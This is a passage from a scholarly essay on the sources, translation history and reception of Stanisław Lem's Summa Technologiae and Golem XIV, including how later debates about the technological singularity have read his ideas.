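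The comparison between machines and living species is older still. Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, describes Lem's reaction to *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history of the idea by the American writer George Dyson. Lem called it solid work but complained that Dyson had published it thirty years after him. Lem overlooked the source of the title, an essay of the same name that the English novelist Samuel Butler published in 1863, a century before *Summa*.

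Even the word "singularity" was in print before Lem's treatise. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his friend Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation about technology speeding up until it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Like Lem, Ulam came from Lwów, but he had left for America before the war. Nothing suggests that Lem knew the remark.

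Lem's contribution was mostly to develop this material further. Butler had made a striking comparison, and Lem worked out in detail where it holds and where it fails, noting for example that an engineer can stop for repairs and a species cannot. Wiener had warned that machines would carry out instructions too literally. Lem built a detailed case in which the instructions are sensible, the safeguards work as designed and the harm still happens. I have found no earlier version of the idea that minds come in levels with stretches of paralysis between them.

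He also read both Western and Soviet scientific literature, which had little contact with each other. The physicist Freeman Dyson, George's father, had suggested that a growing civilisation would eventually enclose its star in a shell to catch all the light. Lem objected that the shell would require terrible sacrifices and only postpone the need to limit births, and that trillions of people could not share one culture. He then cited the Soviet astronomer Davidov, who had argued in *Priroda* that no such shell would hold together.

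Lem knew how hard it is for outsiders to tell invention from borrowing. While writing the novel *Peace on Earth*, he compared programs with genes and arrived at the idea of computer programs that behave like viruses. He thought it almost too fantastic to print, but then found articles in *Newsweek* and *Scientific American* about programs that already fought each other inside computers. He told Csicsery-Ronay that no reader would believe he had thought of it by himself. The same doubt applies to the self-improving machines in *Golem XIV*.

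### Moscow, Warsaw and one author in Kraków

Lem might have belonged to an Eastern European group rather than being a distant member of the English-speaking one. Konior describes Lem's trips to Moscow in the early 1960s, where the astronomer Iosif Shklovsky and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa treated him as a peer. His Russian translators, Ariadna Gromova and Dmitri Bruskin, helped him get books on cybernetics. Konior says that this access made *Summa* possible.

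The main ideas in the chapter on thinking machines in *Summa Technologiae* are British and American. Lem had been reading Wiener in English since the seminar in Kraków in the late 1940s, and his *Dialogues* of 1957 already rested on Wiener and Ashby. His Soviet reading shows up in the chapter too, in the senseless mechanical tortoise and the chess players' eye movements, but it mattered more for the chapter on cosmic civilisations. That chapter starts from Shklovsky's pulsating universe, and in the preface to the first edition Lem acknowledged Shklovsky's *Universe, Life, Mind* (1962), a popular study of life elsewhere.

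Soviet cyberneticians were reading the same foreign books as Lem. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov wrote the introduction to the Russian edition of Ashby in 1959. Majewski connects the sudden official favour for cybernetics with Soviet hopes of engineering society. Lem shared the vocabulary but rejected that use of it, because he did not want a machine to rule any society.

Lem's work has some suggestive parallels in Polish writing on cybernetics. In 1954 the journal *Myśl Filozoficzna* printed dialogues between a supporter of cybernetics and a Marxist critic, in which the supporter ends up as an "ex-follower". Majewski thinks Lem probably read them and may have borrowed the form, though not the content, for his own *Dialogues*. Greniewski, one of the dialogues' three authors, later developed a "theory of Golems". In a 1969 book he defined a Golem as a model that imitates people in at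 least one of four respects: imagination and dreams, language, conceptual thinking, or introspection. Lem's Golem, which appeared four years later, would qualify on language and conceptual thinking alone. Wiener had also used the name, in the title of *God & Golem, Inc.*, so Lem had at least two precedents for it besides the legend.

Majewski places Lem outside Polish cybernetics altogether. In 1988 Piotr Sienkiewicz, who edited the Polish cybernetics journal, proposed Lem as the living "father" of social cybernetics, but Majewski doubts that Lem would have accepted the field as his.

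A closer parallel is Adam Wiśniewski-Snerg's Polish novel *Robot*, published in 1973, the year the first part of *Golem XIV* appeared. Like Lem, Snerg imagined a hierarchy of minds in which humans rank low. The novel's hero learns from a mysterious Mechanism that he is a machine in human form, and the people around him live under the control of beings as far above them as they are above animals. Snerg called such beings superbeings and later set out a theory of them.

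Snerg's superbeings exist before the story starts and are in charge, while Lem's higher minds originate in a laboratory and then leave. Leś points out that Lem, unlike Snerg or the novelist Janusz Zajdel, persistently refuses to put a personal will in control of everything, though he allows that higher beings may exist. Leś finds more energy and passion in Snerg's ideas but calls them empty and naive as knowledge. I know of no evidence that either man took his ladder of beings from the other.

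Konior makes the largest claim for an Eastern European tradition. She argues that people who lived through occupation and imposed modernisation learned to see technology as an invasion by an outside logic. She thinks many of the region's intellectuals came to understand it as an inhuman force that no ideology could tame, without rejecting it for that reason. Lem lived under Soviet and German occupation before he was twenty-five, and the idea fits his remark that a civilisation acts as it must. But the argument explains Lem's temperament better than it establishes a tradition. The other Polish writer she quotes at this point, Tomasz Szerszeń, is discussing how to look at war, not how machines develop. Until someone identifies other authors with a comparable theory of machine minds, the Eastern European tradition consists mainly of Lem.

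### Forty-nine years without an English *Summa*

Readers outside Poland got Lem's two books in very different orders.

| Year | Publication |
|---|---|
| 1964 | *Summa Technologiae* in Polish |
| 1968 | *Summa* in Russian, in Moscow |
| 1973 | First part of *Golem XIV* in Polish |
| 1976 | *Summa* in German, in Frankfurt |
| 1981 | Complete *Golem XIV* in Polish |
| 1985 | *Golem XIV* in English, inside *Imaginary Magnitude* |
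| By 2004 | Parts of *Summa* in English, on Frank Prengel's website |
| 2013 | Complete *Summa* in English |

The treatise reached Soviet readers within four years and West German readers within twelve. Some scholars in Germany took it seriously as forecasting. A 1983 volume records a workshop with Lem on the future of information and communication. Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that one contributor, Gerhard Vowe, had tried to compare Lem's published ideas with what computer science had since achieved. Some Western critics read the treatise in Hungarian.

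*Golem XIV* appeared in English in 1985, 28 years before the treatise behind it, *Summa Technologiae*. Without the treatise's long argument about black boxes, information and regulators, English readers could easily take the book for just a clever story. Prengel, a German software developer, translated the treatise's opening chapter and fragments of three others, and the literary scholar Peter Swirski also translated some passages.

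Several people have tried to explain the delay, some with better evidence than others. The difficulty of the text is well documented. Lem told of a "young lady" who wanted to translate the book but had to give up, and Michael Kandel, who translated *The Cyberiad*, says in Hopscotch Translation's *Translating Eastern European Science Fiction (Part 2)* (2022) that *Summa* is "really quite hard". But the Russian and German translators managed it, and *The Cyberiad*, with its puns and rhymes, can hardly have been easier, so difficulty might explain only a few years of the delay.

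Leś reports that Hayles largely blames Lem himself. She says he responded with bluster to an offer to translate the book, wondering whether American translators were up to the job. The offer and his answer rest on testimony, but Hayles is guessing when she adds that he "apparently" had in mind the sort of money Hollywood pays for the rights to a blockbuster. Lem remembered it differently, saying he was struck that nobody in the West except the Germans had dared to translate the book. Both stories can be true if his answer put people off and he forgot about it, or if the offer came late.

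Leś adds two reasons, the political situation and Lem's lack of a university post. The political reason is weaker, because American publishers brought out one Lem novel after another during the Cold War. The lack of a post is more convincing, because Lem admitted in reply to his Polish critics that he was not a professional in any of the subjects he covered, and an academic press would have noticed. Majewski similarly argues that for years critics classed Lem as a writer of science fiction, a genre they considered inferior, while scientists did not think his essays worth discussing. An American publisher issued a collection of his essays in 1984, but those were about science fiction.

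All this is plausible, but nobody has produced a letter from a publisher rejecting *Summa* for any of these reasons. My guess is that the book's age also hurt its chances. It was over ten years old by the time Lem was famous in America, and in 1986 he admitted that parts of it now described things that already existed.

The English translation came about after the historian and media theorist Mark Poster and the University of Minnesota Press approached Zylinska, also a media scholar, in 2009. The press published the book in a series on electronic media. Its flyer recommended the book to people interested in new media, the life sciences and the relation between technology and humanity, and compared Lem with Dawkins. As far as anyone has recorded, researchers in artificial intelligence were not involved.

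### What the English version changes

Zylinska's translation choices affect how close Lem seems to present-day debates. The Polish word *rozum* means both reason and intelligence. She sensibly translated it as "intelligence" throughout, because astrophysicists and artificial intelligence researchers use that word. But this makes Lem sound more like one of them than he does in Polish, where he is writing as much about reason in the philosophical sense as about intelligence in the engineering sense.

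At least one number seems to have been mistranslated. In the note on Dyson's shell, Lem says it would have about a billion times the Earth's surface, and so room for a billion times as many people. The English text gives the total as three to eight trillion, but three billion times a billion is 3 × 10^18. In Polish, 10^18 is a *trylion*, while an English trillion is 10^12, so the printed total is a million times too small. The error makes Lem's horror at the crowd look exaggerated.

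The tone is a bigger loss, if Kandel is right. He calls the Polish text charming, playful and beautifully written, and says English readers would have no sense of that. Hayles, in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae*, calls the prose ponderous. She suggests that Lem was trying hard to win credit with scientists, and that he wrote more freely a year later in *The Cyberiad*. Kandel's account implies that the original doesn't have the stiffness she is explaining. Her theory may still hold for parts of the book, since she cites the translator as also finding the writing awkward, but a reader with only the English can't test it.

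### The Lem of the revival

Lem had little influence on the people who made the singularity famous. In *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014), the journalist Lee Billings recalls reading the English fragments of *Summa* while attending the 2007 Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The talks were about superhuman machines and uploaded brains, and *Summa* dealt with most of the same topics, but very few of the attendees he asked knew the book, or even Lem. Leś also notes that Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994), which treats nature as both machinery and engineer much as Lem does, mentions him only once, for a short story, and never refers to *Summa*.

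Billings's essay did a lot to change that, and it summarises the information barrier well. But he concludes from the barrier that people can keep control of their fate only by yielding "our agency" to far more powerful minds. Lem's view was close to the opposite, since he wanted machines to find answers and humans always to make the decisions. Billings also says Lem's view makes human obsolescence unavoidable, although Lem allowed that a civilisation could seal itself off and carry on.

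Billings goes wrong again at the end, where he quotes Golem's prophecy that "in casting off man, man will save himself" and takes it as Lem's own view. He criticises Lem for the excessive faith in the human spirit he finds in it, but the prophecy is one of the few opinions of Golem's that Lem expressly disowned.

Other readers have found the same book gloomier. *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, by Prisco, welcomed the English translation for making Lem's ideas accessible to Western readers at last, although a German translation already existed. The word "singularity" in the title credits Lem with too much, because *Summa*, published in 1964, lacks the self-improving machine. Csicsery-Ronay has better grounds for applying the word to Golem. His abstract, printed with that of Hayles, describes the computer as "on the threshold of becoming a singularity".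 In Vinge's sense, a singularity is a turning point in history, which a computer cannot become. The phrase fits the astronomers' sense rather well, since Golem thinks that the greatest minds may turn themselves into black holes.

In the same set of abstracts, Paweł Frelik criticizes *Summa* for paying no attention to the social, economic and political side of technology. This is fair for most of the book, since Lem says almost nothing about who will pay for the phantomatic machines or own the information farms. But it doesn't fit the passages on the economic regulator, where he asks how the owners would react if their machine decided to halve their profits.

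Philosophers have made bolder use of Lem, as in Wojewoda's case for a conscious Golem and Konior's essay on *Summa*. Konior concentrates on what Lem called the "gnostic machine", a device that would produce theories with too many variables for people to handle. She argues that such machines already exist in the form of deep learning, and gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The comparison is only partly right. Nobody can easily follow how AlphaFold reaches an answer, but the answer is a shape, which biologists can look at and check in the laboratory. Lem's machine was supposed to produce the theory itself, and he worried that people would be unable to read it.

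Konior's central idea is that some technologies, which she calls existential, change what human beings are and may ennoble them in ways that have nothing to do with doing each other good or harm. She finds the beginnings of this idea in one sentence of *Summa*'s introduction, where Lem says that man has not yet grown, only his capacity for good and evil. In her reading, the Polish verb, *wyogromniał*, suggests growing in moral stature as well as size. She admits that Lem says this in passing and never returns to it. The idea is absent from the 2013 translation, which says only that man "has not enlarged himself in any way".
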